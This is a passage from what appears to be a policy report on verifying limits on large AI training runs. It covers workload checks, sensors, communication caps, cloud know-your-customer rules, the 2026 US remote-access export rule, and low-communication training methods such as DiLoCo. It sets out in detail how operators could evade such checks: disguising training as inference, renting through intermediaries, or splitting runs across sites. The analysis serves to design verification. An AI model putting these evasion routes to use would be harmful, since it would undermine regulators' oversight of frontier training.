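Scientific work on the same chips needs its own checks, or an operator could declare a training run to be a climate simulation. Baker and colleagues propose repeating a simulation between randomly chosen checkpoints, as with training. If a program examines many separate items, such as possible drug molecules, the verifier could repeat the analysis for a random sample of them. The limits on spare computation and on when results appeared apply here too, but other safeguards against forgery do not. For instance, a verifier can compare an AI model's progress with the usual relation between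 computation and performance, but a physics simulation has no such relation. An agreement could simplify verification by keeping non-AI work out of the monitored data centers, though this would somewhat burden the laboratories that use them.

Scher and Thiergart also suggest a less intrusive variant. Inspectors would see the code of a common job once, while measuring its power draw and network traffic. Afterwards they would only check that the measurements still matched. A dishonest operator would then have to imitate a much narrower range of measurements than a general classifier would accept. This variant suits a data center that runs a few popular models at great scale, but one with hundreds of changing tenants would constantly need new inspections.

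### Sensors and network taps

The total in the accounting above is an upper limit, because chips normally do far less than their maximum. Analog sensors can narrow the gap by measuring how hard the chips worked. Baker and colleagues would attach instruments for power, temperature or electromagnetic emissions and look for declared jobs that run more slowly than they should, chips that use more power than those jobs require, or a physical pattern that does not fit the declared work. Gargiulo and Kulp's probe is an early example. To interpret the readings, however, the verifier has to know how fast an honest, well-designed job would run on the same cluster and how much power it would draw. Baker and colleagues count this among the unsolved research problems.

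Network taps copy some of the data passing between chips or servers. The verifier can compare the copies with what the declared job should have sent, so taps are more informative than power readings. A connection carrying 100 gigabytes a second would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, so a tap could keep only random samples. Tapping the connections between individual chips would reveal more, but those connections are even faster and often proprietary.

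Taps work poorly with the confidential computing that protects cloud tenants, because the operator has to either give the keys for encrypted data to a protected analysis computer or switch the encryption off. Even with readable data, nobody yet has a reliable way to prove from the samples that a cluster ran only the declared program.

Both kinds of device could hide functions for spying or sabotage, so the host would want to examine them, but the verifier would worry that the host had tampered with them. Baker and colleagues propose using simple, published designs that both sides inspect, adding tamper-evident seals, and occasionally dismantling a random sample of the devices.

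### Limiting what chips can exchange

An agreement could restrict communication instead of observing it. Scher and Thiergart would divide a data center into groups of about 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and a very slow one to the outside. The idea depends on training needing to send much more data than inference.

They illustrate this with Llama 3.1-405B. If each group trains its own copy of the model, it must send one correction for each of the 405 billion parameters in every cycle. At two bytes each, that is about 810 gigabytes every 6.2 seconds, or 131 gigabytes per second. A group that runs the model without training it only receives prompts and sends answers. At around 40,000 tokens per second and 17 bits per token, it would need about 85 kilobytes per second, roughly 1.5 million times less.

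Low-communication methods narrow the difference in traffic between training and other work. Scher and Thiergart assume that such methods could cut training traffic ten-thousandfold, to about 13 megabytes per second. They suggest a limit of 125 kilobytes per second, which would still slow training about a hundredfold and leave just enough capacity for text. They present the numbers as an illustration, since the traffic of both training and other work will change.

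Inspectors could verify the arrangement without seeing any code, by examining the cables and network equipment and watching them with cameras. Shielding around each group would block hidden radio links. But loading the full model through the slow connection would take 75 days, so operators would need permission to open a fast one periodically, and the verifier would have to know what passed through it. Models that produce images or video might also need more capacity than the limit allows.

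The protection that communication limits provide also depends on the size of the prohibited run. A group of 128 H100s training on its own at 40 percent utilization would need more than 60 years to reach 10^26 FLOP, but less than eight months to reach 10^24. Communication limits on groups of this size could therefore support a rule about frontier training runs, but would not enforce the much lower limit that Scher and colleagues want.

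### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning blurs the distinction these methods draw between training and inference, which they treat as harmless. A model makes many attempts at a task, such as solving a math problem. A program or another model scores them, and the developer adjusts the model's parameters to make successful attempts more likely. Making the attempts is inference, and it can take up most of the computation.

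Scher and Thiergart raise a related problem. They expect that most of the compute used in training could come to go toward inference that produces new data for the model to learn from. Suppose a run uses 10^26 FLOP, 80 percent to generate text and 20 percent to learn from it. A classifier that labeled every chip correctly would attribute only 2 × 10^25 FLOP to training, well below California's threshold. Communication limits would have little effect on the text generation, because groups of chips can do it without communicating much with one another.

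Compute accounting can also fail, because the verifier might confirm that a job was inference and subtract it as permitted work even though the text it produced was used to train a model. One safeguard against forged records fails too, because it requires the developer to put the data in random order before the run, which is impossible when the model produces the data during the run.

The simplest reply is to have the limit cover all the computation that goes into making a model, including generating its training data. The upper bound from the provider's billing records already includes this computation. Seferis and Fist's rule would still flag a single large job, whatever its mix of training and inference.

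Some physical traces remain too. The developer still has to update the parameters somewhere, and the chips that do so behave like chips in any other training run. The chips that generate text need the new parameters from time to time. Sending them involves large transfers, which a verifier could look for or a communication limit could delay. How much this helps depends on how often the developer has to send new parameters. Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that regulators would have to adjust the limits as training methods change, and that some changes could make the limits useless.

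A developer also needs a capable model to start from, and the original training of that model may be easier to detect. This offers some protection against models that nobody has trained yet, but little when the starting model is already public. DeepSeek-R1, for example, is public, and its training took more computation than Scher and colleagues' treaty would allow.

Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, takes the objection further. A finished model can often do better if it generates many answers or reasons for longer, so a developer could make up for a smaller training run by using more computation when running the model. Measuring training alone would miss this. Ansari reviewed 20 ways of governing inference and rated none of them adequate against a state that runs the model itself. The finding concerns a different kind of rule, but it weakens the case for treating inference as safe by default.

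If a limit includes inference that serves training, the verifier has to distinguish it from inference that serves users. The chips perform the same operations in both cases, but the text they generate goes to different places. To tell the two apart, the verifier has to follow the data or find out who the tenant is and what it wants the text for.

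## Know-your-customer checks by cloud providers

Know-your-customer (KYC) rules require cloud providers to establish who their customers are and, in some schemes, what they use the hardware for. A provider knows how much hardware each tenant rents and can try to infer what the chips are doing, but this information doesn't identify the tenant.

### Four facts about a customer

The account holder is the person or company that signs the contract. The beneficial owner is the person who ultimately owns or controls that company. The end user is whoever runs programs on the hardware, and the purpose is what those programs are for. A check can establish any one of these without establishing the others.

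Suppose a company registered in Singapore rents 29,000 H100s for 100 days. It sends the provider its registration certificate and its director's passport, and pays from a bank account in its own name. The provider confirms that all of this is genuine, so it knows who the account holder is. But the company's shares belong to a holding company in a country that keeps its ownership register closed, so the provider doesn't know who ultimately owns it. The Singaporean company employs no programmers and, for a fee, gives its login details to a laboratory in a third country. The contract describes the work as drug discovery, but the laboratory is training a language model with 10^26 FLOP.

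| Fact | Usual evidence | What may still be unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Account holder | Registration papers, identity documents, payment details | Who controls the company |
| Beneficial owner | Ownership registers, shareholders' declarations | Who uses the hardware |
| End user | Contracts with sub-customers, login records | What the user is computing |
| Purpose | The customer's statement, workload classification | What happens to the results |

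Export controls mostly concern the owner and the end user, so a Chinese company that rents restricted chips may violate the controls even if it only runs a chatbot. A limit on training instead concerns the purpose and amount of computation, so a well-known American developer could break it under its own name, and even the most thorough identity check would not reveal the violation.

### The model in banking

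*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify who their customers are before renting them advanced AI chips. The companies had no such duty at the time. The idea came from banking, where a bank must verify a customer's identity before opening an account, find out who owns a corporate customer, watch for unusual transactions, keep records, and report suspicious cases to the government.

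Egan and Heim's proposed know-your-customer checks for cloud providers would apply only above a compute threshold. They would define the threshold in total operations because providers already bill by the chip-hour and can easily convert chip-hours to operations. One H100 running for an hour at peak 16-bit speed performs about 3.6 × 10^18 operations, so a training run of 10^26 operations takes at least 28 million chip-hours. The government would revise the threshold as training methods improved.

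For customers above the threshold, providers would gather information, look for fraud, keep records and report anyone who matched a high-risk profile drawn up by the government. The Commerce Department would run the scheme and would need more technical staff. Providers would also have to share information with each other, since a customer can divide its work among several of them. Egan and Heim therefore asked for guidance on how competitors could do this without breaking antitrust law.

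They saw cloud access as easier to control than chips. A company cannot recall a chip it has exported or decide how the buyer uses it, but a cloud provider can end a rental at any time. For this reason, they opposed a complete ban on Chinese cloud customers. They expected a ban to take business from American companies and push China toward its own hardware, and preferred rules aimed at the largest users.

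The comparison with banking is imperfect because a cloud provider that respects its tenants' privacy sees how much computing they use but not who receives the trained model. A bank sees both the amount of a payment and where the money goes next.

### What providers would do with the information

Heim and colleagues place identity checks within a larger set of duties. They propose four roles for providers:

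- Securing means protecting models and data against theft and attack.
- Record keeping means storing basic information about who used how much computing power, so that investigators can later trace a model or an incident to a real organization.
- Verifying means checking identities, and also whether a customer's activities match what it has reported.
- Enforcing means restricting or refusing service to customers that break the rules.

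They treat reporting to the authorities as a related but separate duty. Airlines provide a precedent for most of this, since governments already require them to keep passenger records, check identities and refuse boarding to some travelers.

To keep useful records, a provider needs the account holder's real name and the size of the order. Enforcement requires more confidence, because wrongly cutting off a customer halfway through a 100-day run would do serious damage. Licensing would make enforcement easier. If the law required a license for every training run above some size, a provider could refuse a very large order from a customer that had neither a license nor a convincing account of some other use. It would not have to prove that the customer was planning a prohibited run.

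### Cloud rules in the United States

In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required American cloud companies and foreign resellers of their services to verify the identities of foreign customers, including beneficial owners. It would also have required them to report when a foreign customer trained a large model that could assist malicious cyber activity. Heim and colleagues wanted to extend the scheme to American customers working at frontier scale. The department had not issued a final rule by January 2025, when Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, which was the basis for the requirement to report training runs.

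Since then, export controls have been the main instrument. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers them, has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. BIS used to advise that renting out computing capacity was not an export, because the provider sends its customer no goods, software or technology. A rule of October 2023 made this less clear. It stopped exporters from shipping advanced chips to other countries "for an entity" headquartered in China, but did not specify whether renting the chips to such a company counted, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). In July 2026, Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) still described Chinese access to advanced chips through the cloud as lawful.

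The Remote Access Security Act, a bill in Congress, would bring remote access under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the law behind the existing controls, according to the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026). Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) reports that the House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026. Two senators had introduced their own version in December 2025. In *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025), published by Senator Dave McCormick's office, they say that the 2018 law does not explicitly address remote access. The bill had not become law by mid-November 2026, and it lapses if the Senate does not act before the current Congress ends in January 2027.

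BIS then went ahead without it and in mid-November released an interim final rule, which BIS (2026) said should keep companies from using data centers in third countries to get around the restrictions on shipping chips. The rule took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), and the public can comment until 19 January 2027. Because the rule is interim final, it binds companies while BIS considers the comments.

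Exporters now need a license to send advanced chips to a foreign data center if they know that it provides, or will provide, significant computing power to certain companies. The rule covers companies that have their headquarters, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters, in Macau or one of 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 can perform 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 15,832. Its speed doubles for 8-bit operations, which gives the same TPP. According to National Law Review's analysis, the threshold is equivalent to 758 H100s. The threshold applies to all the access that covered companies receive at one data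 center or a group of linked ones.

At 40 percent utilization, 758 H100s would perform about 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP in 100 days. That exceeds the level at which Scher and colleagues would ban training, but is only about a quarter of the EU's threshold. A covered company that used the whole allowance itself would need more than ten years to reach 10^26 FLOP. The 758-H100 threshold is also far stricter than BIS's May 2025 guidance, which directed exporters' attention to data centers above 10 megawatts, since that many chips draw about 0.9 megawatts at 1.2 kilowatts each.

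The rule applies its KYC duty through the exporters that supply data centers with chips. An exporter that wants to show it did not know of a prohibited use must obtain information about the data center's checks on its customers, including whether anyone from a covered country directly or indirectly owns or controls those customers. If the data center cannot or will not provide enough information, BIS presumes that the exporter knew, unless the exporter resolves the doubt before shipping the chips. Data centers therefore have a strong reason to check their customers, since those that don't may be unable to buy more chips.

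A data center operator that starts providing significant access to covered companies after receiving its chips needs a license for the change, even if it played no part in importing them. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that the rule can apply when a permitted customer uses the chips to train or provide models for a company from a covered country. In such cases, knowing the account holder's name and nationality is not enough. Operators that provided significant access before the rule have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a license if they want to continue.

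The chair of the House Select Committee on the CCP welcomed the rule, and the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) describes it as blocking Chinese AI firms from remote access to America's advanced chips. This overstates the rule's effect, because BIS will consider license applications case by case, access below the threshold needs no license under the new control, and the text does not cover computing power rented from data centers inside the United States. The rule also does not limit training as such, so a company from an unrestricted country could rent 29,000 H100s for its own frontier training run without a license under this control.

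The rule's legal basis is also uncertain. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it believed it lacked the authority to regulate cloud services. WilmerHale doubts that existing law supports every part of the rule. BIS also now says that some of these rentals have been illegal since 2023, because it reads the older rule as covering any data center where a Chinese company is the exclusive or primary remote user, with more than half of the total computing power. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past rentals contestable.

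IAPS's policy brief *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* argues that the bill would secure BIS's authority but that the Senate version defines cloud infrastructure too narrowly. Lawmakers are also trying to attach chip controls to the annual defense bill, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). One proposal, the revised AI OVERWATCH Act, would permanently ban China's remote access to the most advanced chips.

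### Rules elsewhere

The EU AI Act places its duties for large models on developers and does not require cloud companies to investigate their customers. If a developer failed to report a run, the regulator would not automatically learn of it from the cloud provider. Since 2017, China's Cybersecurity Law has required companies that provide internet access, domain names or messaging to verify their users' real identities, but this duty is unrelated to the size of a computing job.

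Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centers would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). These figures would help a verifier count chips but not identify who rents them.

### How companies reached restricted chips

Most of the known cases come from press reports, and in several of them the provider knew who its customer was. The Shanghai startup INF Tech rented about 2,300 Nvidia chips in Indonesia, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation summarized in Telepolis.pl's *USA przykręcają śrubę Chinom. To ich zaboli*. The deal reportedly involved 32 GB200 racks and was worth about $100 million. The Indonesian operator bought the hardware only after finding the Chinese customer, so an identity check would have given it no new information.

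The 32 racks have about as much computing power as 5,200 H100s. At 40 percent utilization, they could perform about 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, close to the estimate for training GPT-4. The rental appeared lawful under BIS's earlier advice on cloud services. Today the operator would cross the threshold with a fifth rack and need a license to continue. If INF Tech was the main user of the data center, BIS might also argue that the original export was illegal.

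Telepolis.pl also mentions reports that Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, trained their Qwen and Doubao language models in rented data centers in Southeast Asia. The Russian outlet ServerNews notes in an article on the House bill that ByteDance had also rented Nvidia chips from the American company Oracle, which became known in 2024. Here too the customer was a well-known company. The new rule would not have applied to any of those chips that were in the United States.

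The accusations against Moonshot AI are less clear. NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule* reports that the Trump administration accused the Chinese developer of using Nvidia chips in East Asian data centers. It also reports that Moonshot had sought access in Europe. Neither claim shows what the data center operators knew or whether the access was illegal at the time.

Megaspeed, the intermediary whose unit leased space from DayOne, most resembles the hypothetical company above, but the allegations against it go beyond renting. Commerce Department agents investigated Megaspeed for suspected smuggling and handed the case to the Justice Department in late 2025, according to Lau and colleagues. The Commerce Department blacklisted Megaspeed and six other South-east Asian companies on 23 November 2026, which is an administrative restriction, not a conviction.

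These cases suggest that the law was a bigger obstacle to preventing such rentals than the difficulty of identifying customers. A provider that knew its customer was Chinese and believed the rental was legal had no reason to refuse. Better checks would have made more difference where an intermediary stood between the provider and the end user.

Nvidia has since said that it will no longer sell to buyers that rent more than half of their chips to Chinese companies, a share that matches BIS's reading of the 2023 rule. A data center with 20,000 H100s could rent 9,000 of them to a Chinese developer and stay within that limit, while exceeding the new federal threshold almost twelvefold. Nvidia will also require some overseas cloud providers to verify where its chips are. This would help against smuggling, but it would not detect remote use from another country, because the chips stay where they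 are supposed to be.

### Cost and privacy

Heim and colleagues' KYC scheme would cover only providers with very large clusters and customers whose work costs tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. This is their reply to the objection that KYC checks burden many honest customers to find a few dishonest ones. Checking who owns such a large customer would add little to the cost of the contract.

That reply is weaker for the November 2026 rule. A data center has to look into who owns its customers to find out whether those from covered countries together use more than 758 H100s, so it may have to check many customers who rent far fewer. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that suppliers and operators may need to learn about their customers' customers, and that existing contracts may not give them the necessary information.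 A company whose contracts fall short has to renegotiate them or risk losing access to new chips.

Egan and Heim argue that providers can control how much computing each customer uses without any new intrusion on privacy, because they already have the figures from billing. This is true of usage, but checking ownership and purpose is more intrusive. To establish a beneficial owner, a provider has to collect personal documents from people who may never have dealt with it. To establish the purpose, it has to ask about work that a company may want to keep from its competitors, which may include the provider.

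Foreign governments may not want to store their data with American providers that must report on their customers. Heim and colleagues accept that oversight could make it harder for American companies to sell to foreign public bodies. They suggest that the industry develop common standards that protect privacy, but say that winning wide international support needs more research.

### Customers who leave

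A customer can avoid these checks by using a provider that does not perform them. Heim and colleagues therefore argue that the success of their scheme depends on several countries adopting it. Otherwise, AI work would move to wherever oversight was weakest.

The November rule reduces this problem because it applies to the hardware, so it covers data centers full of Nvidia chips in Malaysia and Indonesia without either country having to adopt its own rule. It also requires a separate license for shipments to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, except when the recipient's headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States. If other countries tolerate evasion, the Commerce Department can restrict imports or blacklist companies.

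Enforcing these checks through US licenses works only as long as customers need American technology. According to Telepolis.pl, chips from the Chinese manufacturers Huawei and Cambricon are slower than Western ones and use more power. A developer can still switch to them if it accepts longer training times and higher electricity use. A Chinese cloud company that uses Chinese chips has no supplier that would lose a US license for failing to ask who its customers are. A treaty would have to make China require such checks itself, and they would still not work against a complicit provider.

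### How much bank checks catch

Banks have run know-your-customer checks for decades, yet the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that authorities seize less than 1 percent, and probably about 0.2 percent, of the criminal money laundered through the financial system. This figure does not measure how often checks identify a criminal, because the police may know about money they cannot seize. It also leaves out anyone the checks deterred. Still, it gives little reason to expect that customer checks alone will stop most of what they target.

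In an experiment described in *Global Shell Games* (2014), the political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman posed as customers and emailed thousands of firms that set up companies for others. International standards required these firms to identify the beneficial owners, the people behind the companies they created. About half of the firms that replied did not ask for proper identification, and about a fifth asked for none. The firms earned fees by creating companies and gained nothing from turning customers away, and resellers of computing power are in much the same position.

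Large training runs should be easier to trace than laundered money. A launderer can spread money across many accounts among millions of honest ones, but an order for 29,000 H100s is rare, and the provider can afford to send someone to the customer's offices. This advantage is smaller for smaller orders, because a provider will not investigate every customer that rents 290 H100s as carefully.

Each missed case also matters more than it does in banking. Banks can miss most criminal money and still make crime less profitable, but a limit on training fails if one developer completes one prohibited run. Even then, investigators who learn about a suspicious model from another source could use customer records to find out who rented the hardware, provided that somebody recorded the end user and not only the intermediary.

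### The purpose of the computation

Identity checks are weakest at establishing what a customer uses the chips for, and the November rule illustrates the difficulty. BIS exempts access to chips for a "commercial recommender system", such as software that suggests products to shoppers or videos to viewers. The chips must be used only for that purpose, and the exporter must report the arrangement. Systems that generate new content do not qualify. Above 758 H100s, whether a data center needs a license can therefore depend on what its customer's programs are for.

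Knowing a customer's identity makes it harder for the customer to sustain a false statement about why it needs chips. The provider could compare the statement with what it knows about the company. An online retailer with millions of shoppers plausibly needs thousands of chips for recommendations, but an unknown firm probably does not.

Measurements would not be enough to show that the customer was breaking the terms of the exemption. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier separates training from other work, but developers train recommender systems too. The provider would need evidence about the model itself, which would require access to code or data, or a trustworthy signed statement from the hardware.

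A customer's identity may also be consistent with more than one use of the chips. ByteDance, for example, needs recommendations for TikTok's users and develops the Doubao language models. Even if a provider established that ByteDance owned the account, controlled the company and used the chips, it would not know whether they were used for recommendations or for language models.

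## How training across distant sites works

Satellite images, workload classification and customer checks cover one data center at a time. They reveal less about a run that a developer has divided among distant sites, since each site holds only a fraction of the chips. Low-communication training makes this practical, but it usually lowers the model's quality somewhat.

### Distributed and decentralized training

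*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes two arrangements that policy debates often confuse. In distributed training, one organization coordinates a run across several distant sites. The paper's example is GPT-4.5, which OpenAI trained in several data centers. In decentralized training, many independent parties contribute hardware and no central body directs the work. The paper's example is INTELLECT-1, which the startup Prime Intellect trained on chips from many contributors on different continents.

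Companies have a legitimate reason to spread a training run over several sites, because they may find enough electricity more easily in several places than in one. Kryś and colleagues put the power demand of the largest runs in 2025 at well above 100 megawatts and cite projections of 5 gigawatts or more by 2030. Using several sites is therefore not in itself evidence of concealment.

A regulator can question or fine the owner of a distributed run, or order the owner to stop it, but a fully decentralized run might have no owner. Its computers would coordinate directly with each other, check each other's work with cryptographic proofs and replace members that dropped out. In 2025, Kryś and colleagues knew of no project that had gone that far. A project that recruits strangers over the internet can hardly keep its existence secret, so decentralized training is mainly a problem of enforcement.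 A state or company that wants to hide a run is more likely to distribute it over sites it controls.

### Three ways to divide the work

In each training step, the chips process a batch of text and calculate a gradient, which contains one correction for every parameter. Engineers divide this work among chips in three main ways, and large runs usually combine them.

In data parallelism, groups of chips hold complete copies of the model, process different parts of the batch and average their gradients.

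Tensor parallelism divides the calculations inside each layer among chips. Each chip computes part of the layer's result, and the chips must combine the parts before starting the next layer.

In pipeline parallelism, different groups of chips hold different layers of the model. Each group passes its results to the next, and the corrections travel through the groups in reverse order.

The amount of data exchanged differs greatly. For example, *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) describes a 10-billion-parameter model trained at Google. The model has 48 layers, each passing 4,096 numbers per token to the next. Suppose a step covers a million tokens, each number takes 16 bits, and tensor parallelism needs about four exchanges per layer.

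| Method | What the chips exchange | Data per step |
|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | One gradient for the whole model | 20 GB |
| Tensor parallelism | Partial results, about 190 times | 1,600 GB |
| Pipeline parallelism | Results and corrections at one boundary between groups | 16 GB |

Latency also makes tensor parallelism impractical over long distances. A signal takes about 5 milliseconds to travel 1,000 kilometers through optical fiber, so 190 exchanges would add almost a second of waiting to every step. Engineers normally keep tensor parallelism within a server or a small group of servers.

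Data parallelism suits distant sites better, since the copies need to communicate only once per step. But sending 20 gigabytes every 10 seconds still requires 16 gigabits per second (Gbit/s). Every site must also wait for the average before beginning the next step, so the slowest link limits the speed of all of them.

### From local SGD to DiLoCo

One remedy is to synchronize less often. In local stochastic gradient descent (SGD), each site trains its own copy of the model for several steps, and then the sites average their parameters. SGD is the basic method of adjusting a model slightly after each batch of data. Researchers have used versions of local SGD for decades, but most synchronized at least every 20 steps.

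*DiLoCo* (Distributed Low-Communication training; Douillard, Feng and colleagues, 2023) extended the interval between synchronizations to hundreds of steps.

1. Every site starts with the same parameters and its own share of the training data.
2. Each site trains its copy for H steps without contacting the others. H is the synchronization interval.
3. Each site subtracts its new parameters from the ones it started with. The difference summarizes everything its copy learned in those H steps.
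4. The sites send out their differences and average them.
5. The average serves as a gradient for updating the shared parameters.
6. Every site receives the updated parameters, and the next round begins.

An optimizer is a rule for turning a gradient into a change in the parameters, and DiLoCo uses two. The inner optimizer works inside each site at every step. It is usually AdamW, a standard choice for language models that adapts the size of the change to each parameter's recent gradients. The outer optimizer works once per round on the averaged difference. With k sites, the shared parameters θ change according to

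θ_new = OuterOpt(θ_old, average of (θ_old − θ_i) over the k sites)

where θ_i stands for the parameters that site i has reached. Suppose that one parameter starts at 1.00, and that training moves it to 0.90 at one site and 0.80 at another. The differences are 0.10 and 0.20, and their average is 0.15. Subtracting this from 1.00 gives 0.85, which is what local SGD would produce. DiLoCo's outer optimizer, Nesterov momentum, also carries over part of the movement from earlier rounds. If the parameter has been falling for several rounds, it will fall further than the plain average suggests. Douillard and colleagues tried several outer optimizers and got the best results with this one.

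The main DiLoCo experiment used a model with 150 million parameters. After 24,000 ordinary training steps, eight workers, each representing a separate site, trained it for another 64,000 steps and synchronized every 500. The model reached a perplexity of 15.02. Perplexity is roughly the number of tokens a model is choosing among when it predicts the next one, so lower is better. Ordinary data parallelism with the same amount of computation reached 15.30 while communicating 500 times as often. A third model, which received eight times as many updates one after another, reached 14.72 but took eight times as long.

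The study showed that training can work with infrequent synchronization, but it tested only small models. The largest had 400 million parameters, about a thousandth as many as Llama 3.1-405B.

### How much data leaves a site

The average rate at which a site must send data follows from a simple formula:

average data rate = model size in bits / (H × step time × compression)

Compression is the factor by which the sites shrink the update before sending it. Without compression, the update for a model with 10 billion parameters at 16 bits each is 160 gigabits. If each step takes 10 seconds, a site that synchronizes at every step must send 16 Gbit/s. A site that synchronizes every 500 steps must send 32 megabits per second (Mbit/s), which many home internet connections can carry.

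The table also applies the formula to Llama 3.1-405B, with the 6.2-second steps from Scher and Thiergart's illustration.

| Synchronization | 10 billion parameters | 405 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Every step | 16 Gbit/s | 1,045 Gbit/s |
| Every 30 steps | 533 Mbit/s | 35 Gbit/s |
| Every 100 steps | 160 Mbit/s | 10 Gbit/s |
| Every 500 steps | 32 Mbit/s | 2.1 Gbit/s |
| Every 500 steps, 4 bits per parameter | 8 Mbit/s | 520 Mbit/s |

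These figures leave out overheads. A common way of averaging the sites' updates passes the data around a ring, so each of n sites sends 2(n − 1)/n times the size of the update. For eight sites the factor is 1.75, which raises 32 Mbit/s to 56 Mbit/s.

The formula also gives an average over the whole round, but the original version of DiLoCo sends the whole update at the end of the round. In the example, a round of 500 steps lasts 5,000 seconds. Sending the update over a 1 Gbit/s link takes another 160 seconds, so the chips are idle for about 3 percent of the time. Over a 32 Mbit/s link, the transfer would take as long as the training, and the chips would be idle half the time.

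Charles and colleagues simulated this effect for a 405-billion-parameter model with 26-second steps. To keep the chips computing at least half the time, ordinary training needed 126.5 Gbit/s between sites, while DiLoCo needed 2.0 Gbit/s when it synchronized every 100 steps. The formula gives 2.5 Gbit/s for DiLoCo, so it is a reasonable way to estimate the scale of the traffic.

DiLoCo would greatly reduce the traffic that an observer sees at a site's boundary. In the 10-billion-parameter example, a site using ordinary data parallelism would need an exceptionally fast connection and would use it continuously, while a site using DiLoCo would send 20 gigabytes about every 83 minutes over a connection that a small office might have. A commercial data center that stores backups or serves video could send much more than that.

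The traffic would still be too large to be explained by some other uses of the chips. The example run averages 4 megabytes per second, nearly 50 times what Scher and Thiergart estimated for a group of 128 chips answering text prompts, and 32 times the communication limit they proposed. How useful this is to a verifier depends on the site's other traffic and on whether the verifier has any reason to examine the site.

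The reduction applies only to traffic between sites. Within each site, the chips still run ordinary training steps, with the same optimizer updates and heavy traffic between servers. A sensor inside the building could therefore detect training in the same way as in any other run. The run also needs at least as much computation as before, so it doesn't use fewer chips or less electricity in total.

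### Streaming DiLoCo

Three later versions of DiLoCo address its practical weaknesses, and each changes the pattern of traffic differently. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard, Donchev and colleagues, 2025) reduces the burst of data at the end of a round by dividing the model into fragments of several layers each and synchronizing them at different times. For instance, if two fragments are each synchronized every 100 steps, the sites might exchange the first after step 100 and the second after step 150. The total amount of data stays the same, but the peak is lower.

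They also let the chips keep training while a fragment is in transit. When the averaged fragment arrives a few steps later, each site blends it with its own newer version. Finally, they shortened each number in the updates to 4 bits and saw no sign of a loss in quality.

In simulations of models with 1, 10 and 100 billion parameters, Streaming DiLoCo kept chips computing 95 percent of the time with links of 1 to 5 Gbit/s. Ordinary data parallelism needed 100, 200 and 300 Gbit/s, respectively. Streaming DiLoCo's bandwidth requirement barely grew with model size because larger models take longer to compute each step, which leaves more time for sending data. The actual training experiments were smaller, using two copies of models with up to 4 billion parameters, and reached a quality similar to ordinary training.

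Too much compression makes the model worse. When Google researchers tested shorter numbers on a 2-billion-parameter model, using 4 bits per number raised the model's loss (its average error in predicting the next token) by only 0.09 percent, but using 2 bits raised it by 32 percent. More elaborate compression may do better, so a verifier should not treat 4 bits as a permanent minimum.

### Decoupled DiLoCo

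Those compression tests come from *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026), which mainly addresses hardware failure. In earlier versions of DiLoCo, every site must finish its steps before any can synchronize, so one broken or slow site delays the rest. In Decoupled DiLoCo, each group of chips, called a learner, trains at its own pace. A central program, the syncer, collects fragments from whichever learners are ready, waits briefly for slower ones, and gives more weight to learners that have processed more text. It then sends the updated fragment back. A learner that fails can later copy its parameters from a working one and rejoin.

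With 24 fragments and an interval of 24 steps, the learners send one fragment at every step. Their traffic is nearly steady, so it lacks the periodic bursts that would make the original DiLoCo recognizable.

The researchers compared Decoupled DiLoCo with ordinary data parallelism on models of 2, 5 and 9 billion parameters, using eight learners. At 9 billion parameters, Decoupled DiLoCo averaged 68.0 percent on text benchmarks, against 67.8 percent for ordinary training. On benchmarks with images, it averaged 55.3 percent, against 56.2 percent. Results were similar for mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their parameters for each token.

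The researchers also tested the method over real distances, using eight learners in four regions of the United States to train a 12-billion-parameter model over links of 2 to 5 Gbit/s. According to Douillard (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo*, Google DeepMind's announcement of the work, this was more than 20 times faster than conventional synchronization. Training was about as fast as with all eight learners in one data center. The researchers call the comparison with conventional training somewhat contrived because they had not reserved the extra bandwidth that a company planning a large conventional run would.

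The announcement's figures of 198 Gbit/s for ordinary training and 0.84 Gbit/s for Decoupled DiLoCo come from a simulation that assumes a 5-billion-parameter model, eight data centers, one-second steps and 4-bit updates. Even the lower figure is far above the 32 Mbit/s in the earlier example, because the steps are ten times shorter and the learners synchronize about twenty times as often. Google's real test showed that a company can train across its own data centers over existing links, but it did not test training over an inconspicuous connection.

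In a simulation with 1.2 million chips, each of which failed about once a year, Decoupled DiLoCo did useful work 88 percent of the time. The figure for ordinary training was 27 percent, or 58 percent if it could continue with fewer chips after a failure. A run that can continue after losing a learner to a power cut could also continue after losing one to an inspection, so closing one site would slow the run but not end it. Learners can also join partway through and use different generations of chips, so the sites a verifier is looking for may change from month to month.

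### Factored Gossip DiLoCo

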